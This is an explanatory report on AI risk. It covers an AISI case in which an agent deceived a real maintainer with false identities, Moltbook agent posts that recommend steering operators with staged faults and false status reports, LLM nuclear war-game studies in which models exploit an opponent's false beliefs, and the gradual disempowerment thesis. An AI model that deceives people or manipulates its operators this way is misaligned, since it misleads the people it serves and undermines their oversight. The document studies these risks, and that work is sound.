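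AISI also could not say when, if ever, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The agent did try to deceive a real person, but if it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, its conduct is weaker evidence of how it would treat someone it knew to be real. Such confusion can arise in security tests. In separate incidents that Anthropic disclosed, testers had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic plans to assess the AISI transcripts as well.

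The AISI case supports the claim that a system may choose to manipulate people as a step in a task someone gave it. It is poor evidence that the system is good at manipulation, since the maintainer refused. The best evidence of skill comes from experiments in which the model was told to persuade people who had agreed to a conversation. None of these cases shows a system choosing to steer people unprompted and also succeeding on something that really mattered to them.

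### What agents write about people

If AI agents chose to use people because they thought little of them, there might be signs of it beforehand in what the agents write. Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and comment, mostly to one another. For *How Agents Represent Humans*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) collected about 1.1 million posts and a similar number of comments from 103,408 agents. They searched for sentences that might generalise about humans, and had a language model classify the 17,343 they found. When the agents judged humans, they mostly judged their competence, usually unfavourably, describing them as slow, inattentive or unable to understand. Negative judgements stayed at around 40 to 46% throughout the period.

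These figures describe a small part of the network, because only about one post in 74 contained even a candidate sentence. Xu and colleagues also searched for hostile posts and found a small set. Some described human supervision as a leash or a security weakness. Others recommended steering human operators with staged faults, false status reports or emotional mirroring. Because the search was targeted, it shows that such posts exist but not how common they are.

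It is unknown whether the agents' posts predict their behavior. Xu and colleagues studied what agents wrote and did not check whether an agent that recommended staged faults ever staged one. Some of the posts may reflect a persona that an owner assigned, or echo stories about rebellious machines in the training text. An agent can also manipulate people without feeling contempt for them. AISI attributes the false identities to the agent's repeated attempts to find a way to finish a hard task, and does not mention hostility to people.

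The posts could still affect what other agents do by giving them ideas. Xu and colleagues found 36 posts that used dehumanising names for people, such as "meatbags", and had received comments. Commenters on 11 of them used the same kind of name, including five commenters who had never used one before. The sample is tiny, and these agents copied only vocabulary. In the AISI runs, agents acted on what another agent had written, following instructions it had left in public and using that agent's accounts. An agent may therefore be more likely to act on a post about managing its operator if the advice would help it finish a task.

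To test whether AI agents' statements predict their behavior, researchers would have to compare what the same agents write with what they later do. War games allow a limited version of this test if a model has to tell its opponent what it intends to do before it chooses a move.

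## Who decides when AI enters war and crisis planning?

No government is known to have given an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* quotes Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, as saying that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that such models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. Advisers can largely settle a decision before it reaches the person who formally makes it.

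### From the sensor to the order

Software can do some of the work at each stage of a military decision. It can search satellite images and intercepted calls for signs of the enemy, propose targets or draft plans, and rank them by expected results. In some weapons, it can also carry out the attack.

Suppose a program flags six lorries on a country road as a missile unit. Another program drafts three responses (bomb the lorries, jam their radios or block the road) and recommends bombing. A colonel reads the summary and approves the bombing. If the lorries were carrying flour, the decisive mistake happened before she saw anything. She also never considered sending a drone for a closer look, because that wasn't on the list. The second program had agenda control over her, like the program that cut two hundred job applications to three.

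A commander who reviews an AI's proposals has less control as they come faster. With 20 proposals in an eight-hour shift, she has 24 minutes for each. With 400, she has 72 seconds, which is enough to read a summary but not to question it. She can still reject any proposal, but she would need information the summary leaves out to do so with good reason, so her role becomes more approving than commanding. She will also find it hard to insist on more time if she fears that an enemy with faster software will strike first.

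AI can also influence officers long before a crisis. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes an exercise in which fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives played against a Russia whose decisions came from ChatGPT. Officers who train against such an opponent may come to expect a real one to behave the same way. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that AI affects nuclear strategy mainly through this kind of influence on how people think about escalation and bargaining, not through machines that decide on launches.

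### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

A language model's recommendations in a crisis therefore matter even if it controls no weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two invented states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear warheads (1,944 to 347) but fewer army divisions (16 to 140). The seven scenarios included a race for mineral deposits and a plot to overthrow a government.

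In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced what it intended to do, which Payne calls the signal, and separately chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options described only in words. Payne also gave each option a number, hidden from the models, that marked its place on a ladder of escalation adapted from one the American strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965.

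| Hidden numbers | What the options involve |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture of restraint |
| 0 | Returning all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven steps from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Four nuclear signals, from an announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration to a threat against the enemy's forces |
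| 450 to 725 | Three levels of nuclear strike on military targets |
| 850 and 950 | Two threats of a strategic strike, such as one against major cities |
| 1000 | A nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres |

The side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two rungs, and a lead of five points won the game. Claude won eight of its twelve games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini won four.

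These totals combine scenarios with and without a deadline, and the results reversed between the two. Without a deadline, Claude won all six of its games and GPT-5.2 lost all four. With one, Claude won two of six and GPT-5.2 won six of eight. GPT-5.2's median highest rung rose from 175 to 900. The deadline may not fully explain this, because those scenarios also tended to have more frightening stakes, such as the destruction of the government. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two. Either way, an official who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the slower crises would have been badly misled about the advice it might give in an urgent one.

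### What the 95% counts

Summaries of the study spread the figure of 95% but differ on what it measures. Axios reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to nuclear signalling in its headline, threats of nuclear strikes in its first sentence and tactical nuclear use in a quotation from Payne.

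In 20 of the 21 games, both sides reached at least rung 125, the announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The number of games in which at least one side reached rung 450 or higher, which Payne describes as tactical nuclear use, was also 20. That description is slightly too strong, because at rungs 850 and 950 a player only threatens, and Payne notes three occasions on which a player made such a threat without an accompanying nuclear strike. The share of games in which a nuclear weapon was used may therefore be somewhat lower.

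The figure also counts games, not moves, so a long game with a single strike still counts. Of roughly 650 moves, Payne tabulates only 28 at rung 450 or higher that the rival had a turn to answer. Rung 1000, all-out nuclear war, came up three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 chose 950 in one game and 725 in another, but random accidents in the simulation raised both moves to 1000. These accidents could push a nuclear-level move up by one to three rungs.

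Such accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. A critic on the forum LessWrong objects, in *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, that the accidents could only raise the level of a move. Some of the escalation therefore came from Payne's rules. But the accidents do not explain the general pattern, since the moves GPT-5.2 chose in those two games were already extreme.

The rival seldom backed down after a nuclear move. Across 268 moves at rung 125 or higher, it de-escalated on the next turn 25% of the time. For moves at rung 450 or higher, Payne gives 18% in one place and 14% in another. If real opponents reacted like these models, an adviser who recommended a nuclear threat to end a crisis would usually be wrong.

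### Did the models deceive one another?

The separate signals make it possible to compare what a model announced with what it did, a comparison that the study of the agents' posts on Moltbook did not include. Claude's moves came within 50 points of its signals in 72% of turns, GPT-5.2's in 75% and Gemini's in 50%. Payne interprets Claude's record as a strategy of building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later. When Claude's moves were below rung 200, 84% of them matched its signals. Between 200 and 500, 70% went further than it had announced, and above 500, 60% did.

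The ladder may explain part of this. The upper conventional rungs are only ten points apart, so a player could announce an exchange of artillery fire, begin an all-out conventional war, and still count as matching its signal. Among the nuclear options, a one-rung difference usually counts as a mismatch. Higher moves are also more likely to have overshot whatever the player announced. As Payne describes the turns, neither side saw the other's signal until both had moved, so a false signal could not mislead anyone about the move it accompanied, though it could affect the player's reputation later.

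In one of Payne's most striking examples, an accident caused the gap between what GPT-5.2 announced and what happened. In the game about the plot to overthrow the government, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign against Gemini. Payne lists a signal of 725 and an action of 1000, but GPT-5.2 had chosen 725, exactly as announced, and the accident raised it to 1000. GPT-5.2 did depart from its signal one turn earlier, when it announced a nuclear threat and carried out only a conventional attack.

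The models' private reasoning is better evidence. After one accident, Claude noted that the rival didn't know the escalation was unintended, and that this might give cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. Like the planner in the permit example, it treated the other side's false belief as useful. Accidents occurred in 46 turns, and the prompts invited the models to consider telling the other side, but none of them ever did. However, the rival was another program, in a game that each side was supposed to win.

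### Why nobody surrendered

No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest move they made was to return forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or in 6.9% of moves. Payne calls the absence of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may have made surrender unavailable to the models, or that they may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

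The game's design is a simpler explanation. Territory went to whichever side escalated further, so a concession gave up ground for nothing in return. The instructions also discouraged concessions. In one scenario, the player was told that backing down would cause allies to defect, and in another, that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. A player trying to win had hardly any reason to concede. In 1962, John F. Kennedy helped to end the Cuban missile crisis by secretly agreeing to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, but such a bargain was impossible in Payne's game because one side's gain was always the other's loss.

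The models were also playing assigned roles. The instructions described one state's leader as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk, and some of Gemini's statements about its own unpredictability come from games in which it played him. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style throughout. This supports his claim that the models differ, but it does not show how any of them would behave without an assigned role. He also accepts that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding.

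No people played the game in Payne's study. He contrasts the language models with the historical record since 1945, in which leaders risked losing real cities. Clark, in *Import AI 446*, a newsletter about AI research, summarised the study as showing that the models use nuclear weapons earlier and more often than humans in the same scenarios, but Payne did not make that comparison.

### Other war games

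The best-known earlier result is from *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024). *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes their simulations, in which eight agents ran eight countries, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tested escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in some cases they used nuclear weapons. But according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, and the nuclear cases were rare outliers. The same paper reports that Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar results with twelve newer models.

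Not every simulation turns out this way. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states that had a bitter border dispute and were in a crisis. They expected escalation because of the work by Rivera and Payne, but the states avoided war for several turns, although they staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson had to raise the stakes to look for further escalation.

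Evidence comparing language models with humans is limited. In a war game by Max Lamparth and co-authors (2024), language models and national-security experts responded to the same crisis between the United States and China. The game did not include nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' answers could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed.

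Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tried to measure such shifts. They had eight models advise real countries in 76 nuclear crisis scenarios and 75 other scenarios, such as arms-control talks. In each crisis, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22%, depending on the model.

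In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) got very different results from a single decision in an invented board game. The model advised a country that had already armed its nuclear weapons and faced an opponent that could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians and said the leadership expected to win. In one version, the country was already far ahead and would have won without a strike.

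GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, so its results show how much depends on the test.

| Test | GPT-5.2's situation | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | A crisis of up to 40 turns | Reached rung 450 or higher in 17% of its games |
| Payne, with a deadline | A crisis of 12 to 20 turns | Reached rung 450 or higher in every game |
| Touchent | The last round of a board game that it was already winning | Launched in all 30 runs in English |
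| Jensen and colleagues | Multiple-choice advice to a real nuclear power | Recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers |

A model that launches every time in a game with nothing to lose, but almost never when advising a real country, seems to be responding to the kind of task it has been given, so it would be a mistake to average these rows into a single tendency. This is reassuring if a military planning tool presents crises as real, but less so if the tool describes war as a contest to win or if the model mistakes a real crisis for an exercise.

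Language also had a large effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6's decisions, though it should not matter. When the strike was unnecessary, the model launched in 40% of Touchent's runs in English and in none in Japanese. With an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning included moral concerns that were not in the prompt. GPT-5.2 and several other models launched in nearly every run, regardless of language.

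In Jensen and colleagues' tests, the models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. That gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. The advice also varied when the models answered the same question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would see one confident answer, with no sign that asking again might produce a nuclear threat. Asking five times would reveal the disagreement, but not a mistake repeated in every answer. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in these crises and also recommended nuclear use most often.

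When Jensen and colleagues repeated some of the crisis questions with "None of the above" added, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. In most of those answers, they combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. The researchers had used fixed options partly because military planners also draw up several courses of action for a leader to compare, but a leader might also want something that is not on the list.

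### How closely do people check?

Unstable advice would do less harm if people caught its mistakes. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft and could take advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Participants also relied more on advice when the task was harder and when they had heard that the adviser was highly trained or thoroughly tested.

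A short course on AI might therefore make an officer more trusting, although Horowitz and Kahn compared different people rather than training anyone. Their participants were members of the public at a screen, who faced neither combat nor pressure from a superior to answer. The bias might be weaker in people with professional training, or stronger under pressure.

The most detailed public account of AI-assisted targeting comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. He based his report on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and served as a stamp of approval. According to the officers, the check was often little more than confirming that the target was a man, although the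 army knew the program was wrong in about 10% of cases.

At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. If the error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake, and confirming that a target was male would have caught very few of those errors. The Israeli military disputed the account, saying that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous and outsiders cannot inspect the system, so the report is strong evidence of how some of them described their work but weaker evidence of how the whole army worked.

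If the officers' account is right, an officer still approved each name, and the army could point to that approval, but he had neither the time nor the information to disagree. A commander's demand for more targets would have been enough to keep the checks short, even if the program did nothing to steer the officer.

### What the rules ask of the person

The main rule for the American military is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense revised in 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every strike. Senior officials must approve some of the most autonomous weapons before development and again before the weapons enter service. These officials can exercise real judgement, with time and evidence, but they are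 judging a type of weapon and cannot know whom it will attack. Because the directive is about weapons, it largely does not cover a separate language model that drafts options for a colonel.

Nuclear commitments focus on the final decision to launch. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said something similar, all except Israel and North Korea. Such a promise is worth having because it rules out a machine that launches by itself. But a president with a few minutes to pick from three options would technically keep the promise even if a model had assessed the attack, written the options and recommended one. Other states would also find it hard to check what had happened. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military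 AI Risks* argues more generally that arms control depends on verification, and that nobody has a method for verifying whether an advanced model's decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation.

A group of government experts has been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2017, under a convention on conventional weapons. The group works by consensus, so a few states can hold up the rest. By early October 2026 the talks had not led to a binding treaty, and the convention's next review conference was due in November. Drafts have called for human judgement and control suited to the context. That could require much more than a signature if states agreed on what an operator must know, how long she must have, and whether she can call off an attack. However, the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, so they probably don't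 cover a list of names that an officer approves, even if he spends only 20 seconds on each.

A supplier can also set limits in its terms, and the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over limits of this kind. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. According to Axios, the American military's use of Anthropic's Claude during the raid on Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 led to the standoff. By 26 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reportedly given Anthropic until that Friday to remove its restrictions, according to Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation*.

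Each side had a reasonable case about who should decide. Voters can remove a government but not a company's management, so it seems odd for a private firm to set limits on national defence. But the firm knows its model's weaknesses, and a government that buys a tool has no obvious right to make the maker vouch for uses the maker considers unsafe. The restriction on autonomous weapons would have kept a person in the decision to attack but, like the directive, would not have given that person more time or better options. Claude could still have helped plan the strikes that person approved. The restriction also bound only Anthropic's customers. Elon Musk's company xAI had signed an agreement to let the military use its model Grok in classified systems, so a commander who found one supplier's terms too strict could turn to another.

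## How could people lose influence when no AI is trying to take it?

A supplier that refuses an order may lose it to another supplier, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggested. The same can happen to anyone who keeps a person in a job that a machine does faster. A bank that insists on human loan officers may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if the second bank has nothing against loan officers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that many such choices could add up to a permanent loss of human influence over economies, states and cultures. This could happen without any AI seeking power, even if each one did exactly what its user asked.

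The thesis is mainly about whether people still take part in decisions, and whether they could regain that role if they lost it. The argument includes manipulation but doesn't depend on it.

### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments shape everybody's future. They broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
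2. People keep these systems on their side by deliberate acts, such as voting and buying, and also because the systems depend on human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Each system affects the others, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
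6. If the systems drift far enough, especially together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the end they might not be able to feed themselves.

The first claim doesn't imply that present institutions are just. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. But even the worst regimes needed people to run them, which left people some influence and tended to bring down regimes that could not meet basic needs.

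The whole argument depends on machines becoming cheaper or better than people in almost every role, including management, art and companionship. Someone who expects people to keep doing a large class of work can accept most of the list and still reject the conclusion.

### Being needed

Voting, boycotting a company and going on strike are forms of explicit control, which are deliberate ways to influence a system. Implicit alignment is the tendency of economies, states and cultures to serve people because they need people's work and cooperation. Suppose a mining company pays for the clinic in a remote town, partly because the law requires it and partly because the company needs healthy miners who will stay. If machines do the digging, the company has only the legal reason to keep paying.

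Explicit control also often depends on people being needed. If the company had closed the clinic in the old days, the miners could have stopped work, but a strike by people who no longer mine has no effect. People also lose influence as customers when they have no income to spend. Votes are more secure because everybody keeps one, but they take effect only if officials and soldiers act on the result. Kulveit and colleagues think people easily overlook implicit alignment because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

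### An economy with fewer workers

The economy depends on people as both buyers and workers. According to statistics that Kulveit and colleagues consulted in December 2024, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output in the United States, and pay for work makes up about 60%, a share that has hardly moved in over a century. The two roles support each other. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas work for pay, and he can afford it because somebody pays him for his own work.

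Labour's share of income stayed stable through tractors, assembly lines and computers, which seems to count against the thesis. Kulveit and colleagues answer with a distinction from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so workers moved to other ones. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to know what to calculate. AI may do that part too, which would leave people no other tasks to move to. This is a forecast about what AI will be able to do, so a century of stable figures can't confirm it or rule it out. Figures from 2024 are also too early to show the effect of later systems.

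Wages might give little warning that people are going to lose their place. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues use, wages rise for a while as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before machines have taken over the last one. This is probably because cheap machine work at first makes the remaining human work more valuable, much as cheap bricks create more work for bricklayers. Later, too few tasks remain to employ everyone who needs a job. Rising wages therefore wouldn't show whether people will keep their place in the long run.

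Several pressures push firms to replace people with machines. A firm that has people check every decision may be slower than its rivals. Each new surgeon takes many years to train, while a company can copy a program for the cost of the computers that run it. Employers must pay payroll taxes on workers and follow minimum-wage and safety laws, but few comparable rules apply to software. Students who expect machines to take over a profession may also decide not to train for it, so employers run short of people and buy the machines sooner.

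*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of AI risks to whole societies, describes how automation could continue even after people can no longer afford what the machines make. In its story, companies adopt software to assist their managers, then find that it can do the managing. Firms that keep human staff can't match the prices of firms that don't, so they close or automate too. Eventually, fully automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing supply one another with everything they need.

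Critch and Russell call this group a production web. For some time it also makes cheap goods for people, and quality of life improves in almost every country. But its members could stay in business even if people stopped buying. Competition creates the web because faster companies win and prefer to deal with other fast companies.

The story is fiction, so it shows only that such a loop is conceivable. In reality, the companies' human shareholders would presumably want something for their money. Still, Kulveit and colleagues report that in 2024 Critch's personal estimate was a 50% chance, on top of other risks from AI, that humanity would gradually hand over control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction.

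### A larger output and a smaller share

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and pays 60 of it in wages. AI then triples output to 300, with prices unchanged. If the wage share falls to 25%, workers receive 75, a quarter more than before, while the amount that goes elsewhere grows from 40 to 225. This is a relative loss, and many workers might not feel it as a loss.

If the economy grows from 100 to 300 while the wage share falls to 10%, total wages fall from 60 to 30. This is an absolute loss, and it becomes absolute disempowerment if 30 no longer covers food and shelter. At a share of 20%, wages would stay at 60, so workers lose in absolute terms only if the share falls below that.

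Price changes can move that line. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems might compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. If the price of basic needs doubled as a result, wages of 75 would buy only as much of them as 37.5 did before. People could then have trouble paying the rent even if entertainment became almost free.

Kulveit and colleagues also count returns on capital and government transfers as income, so even a wage share near zero need not mean poverty. Suppose wages are 30 and the government adds 45 from taxes on the other 270. People again have 75 to spend, but the 45 is less secure because they can defend it only by voting and protesting, whereas workers can refuse to do the work that earns them the 30.

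### Taxes, soldiers and officials

Governments have historically needed their citizens' money, labour and military service. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, see this need as a main reason governments became more responsive. Rulers who want skilled workers and willing soldiers have reason to build schools and extend rights, even if they care little for either. Kulveit and colleagues write that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education, which helped bring about democracy two generations later.

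Suppose a government collects 80% of its revenue from people's work and 20% from companies that run AI systems. A general strike could cost it most of its income, so it has to listen to workers. If the proportions reverse, the same strike puts only 20% at risk, and the government has more to fear from an AI company that talks of moving its data centres abroad.

A government also has to keep its army and police on its side. If it badly mistreats the groups its soldiers come from, the soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers may also refuse to fire on a crowd. Autonomous weapons would weaken both checks, and AI surveillance could help the police break up a protest before it fully forms.

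Officials restrain the state in smaller ways. A clerk can overlook a missed deadline, and a judge can find a reading of the law that spares somebody. If AI systems draft, interpret and apply the rules, this discretion shrinks. The rules may also grow so complicated that people need AI to understand them.

Rulers still have good reasons to automate. Rival states may do it first. Software costs less than clerks, works at night and, if the government really controls it, takes no bribes and builds no power base of its own. Citizens might well like the results, since crime could fall and services improve. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a state where people keep voting while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and how to interpret existing ones. Those politicians would be in much the same position as the colonel who chose from a program's list of three responses.

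Voters might barely notice that they are losing influence. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a reason in *What failure looks like* (2019), an earlier account of a slow loss of control. Machine learning works best on goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test which message gets Bob to vote for Alice, but no such test shows whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints might do so by reducing crime or by discouraging people from complaining, which may be easier, and the figures would look equally good either way. Christiano expected people to keep correcting such measures until doing so became too hard for human reasoning.

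Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". He was describing what happens if researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what people intend, and the second half of his post is about systems that seek influence for themselves. Kulveit and colleagues, however, don't need to assume either. In their account, a police force could have a perfectly obedient AI system and still lose its reasons to care what the public thinks.

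### What oil money has done to governments

Some governments already live largely on rents such as oil revenue rather than on money their citizens earn. Political scientists call them rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as an analogy for states that live on taxes from AI. *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, by Smith and Waldner, traces the idea to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. He observed that such governments could spend without taxing, which made them independent of their citizens and better able to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents, an argument later writers summed up as "no representation without taxation".

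Oil seems to help autocrats stay in power. Ross's 2015 review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, cites an analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. In the data Ross used, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico made a successful transition to democracy between 1960 and 2008.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, had challenged this view. With data going back to 1800, they found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold democracy back. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate. Andersen and Ross attribute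 the change to governments receiving more of the oil profits. A handful of international companies had kept most of those profits until, largely in the 1970s, governments took over their oil industries or forced better terms.

If AI followed the same pattern, a government would still depend on its citizens as long as private companies kept the profits. It would become independent of them once it could collect the money itself, through taxes or ownership. Unfortunately, taxing AI profits to support people who had lost their wages would also give the government this independence.

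Smith and Waldner doubt that there is a general pattern. They argue that oil's harmful effect is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that elsewhere oil may even have helped new democracies last. Indonesia and Mexico, both major producers, became democratic at the end of the twentieth century. They argue that oil's political effect varies with a country's institutions and with the groups its rulers rely on.

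The evidence is also mixed for countries that were democratic before the oil money came. Some of the studies Ross reviewed find that oil makes democracies more stable, and others find no such effect. A smaller group finds that it stabilises rich democracies with strong institutions and endangers poorer ones. The evidence on oil therefore better supports the idea that autocrats with their own income are hard to replace than the idea that such income destroys established democracies. For most rich countries, the gradual disempowerment thesis depends on something closer to the second idea.

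It is also uncertain whether taxes explain the pattern. Ross calls the cross-national correlations "somewhat fragile", perhaps because the data are poor. A field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia provides more direct evidence. Villagers in the taxation part of the experiment monitored public officials more closely, while those in the windfall part did not. This supports the link between paying taxes and monitoring officials, though at the level of a village rather than a national government.

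The analogy may be too mild in one respect, because oil money replaces citizens' taxes but not their labour. The Shah of Iran had plenty of oil money, but in 1978 the oil workers went on strike, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and his regime fell. A ruler with automated oil fields and an automated army would not have faced a strike by oil workers or an army that stopped defending him.

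### Culture that no longer needs people

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to include beliefs, practices and values as well as art. A song or a religion lasts only if people keep passing it on. Some ideas spread because they help the people who hold them, as a good recipe does, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. But the harm that ideas can do has been limited, because an idea that ruined every community that adopted it would tend to disappear along with those communities.

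AI systems can already write songs and recommend them, and other AI systems can learn from the results. An idea might then last because machines reproduce it easily, regardless of how it affects people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and later models learned from these texts. A few lines of prompting were then enough to make another company's model behave like Sydney.

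Sydney did little harm, and it spread mostly through people who found it fascinating, so it is at best a partial example of a culture that doesn't need people. The agents on Moltbook that picked up one another's rude names for humans are a closer example, but very few agents did this.

People take up AI in this part of life largely because they like it. It offers patience and affection, often scarce elsewhere, and it costs less than a tutor or a therapist. As more of what people read and discuss passes through AI, it becomes harder to avoid AI without losing touch with friends. Societies learn to be wary of new technology, as they learned to distrust spam email, but that takes years, and AI may produce new dangers faster than that.

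Human culture could flourish even while it lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but whose cultures are marginal in the countries around them. If people lost influence in absolute terms, ideologies that machines sustain could do far more harm, because they would survive losing their human followers.

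Loss of influence is harder to define in culture than in the economy, because culture shapes what people want. People who grew up on stories and values from machines might be content with them and still have lost part of their agency, like a shopper whose wants came from an advertiser.

### When one system leans on another

Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that such influences can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies used their money for decades to sway both politicians and the public. Most of the largest social media sites already belong to companies that have invested heavily in advanced AI, so economic power over AI comes with some power over culture. Similar incentives to adopt AI also operate in the economy, culture and government, so all three may be too weakened to correct one another.

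A repair may also move the problem elsewhere, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. In the earlier example, wages have fallen to 30 and the government has restored people's income by paying them another 45. But the government now needs them less, so they have lost most of their economic hold over it, and it has gained one over them because it provides 60% of what they live on. It could cut payments to a region that voted against it, or let them fall behind prices, and the people there would have little work to withhold.

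This does not make redistribution a mistake, since the same people would otherwise have only 30. Pensioners already live on transfers and keep their political influence, but their states still need the workers who pay for the pensions.

Attempts to protect culture or democracy can also shift the burden from one to the other. A government that regulates AI-made media to protect its citizens gains power over what they read and hear. Giving citizens more direct power over the government would help prevent abuse, but any views that machines had persuaded them to adopt would then have more effect on policy. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several remedies but say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

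In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden AI takeover, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative kind, many smaller harms spread from one system to another, weakening the economy, politics and security until a further shock causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. Her scenario for 2040 combines manipulation, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and the loss of nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

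Gradual disempowerment, unlike Kasirzadeh's scenario, does not require a final collapse. A rich and orderly society in which people no longer decided anything important would count as disempowered, even if output had grown and crime had fallen throughout the transition. Both accounts have met objections, including those in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which examines the mechanisms they rely on.

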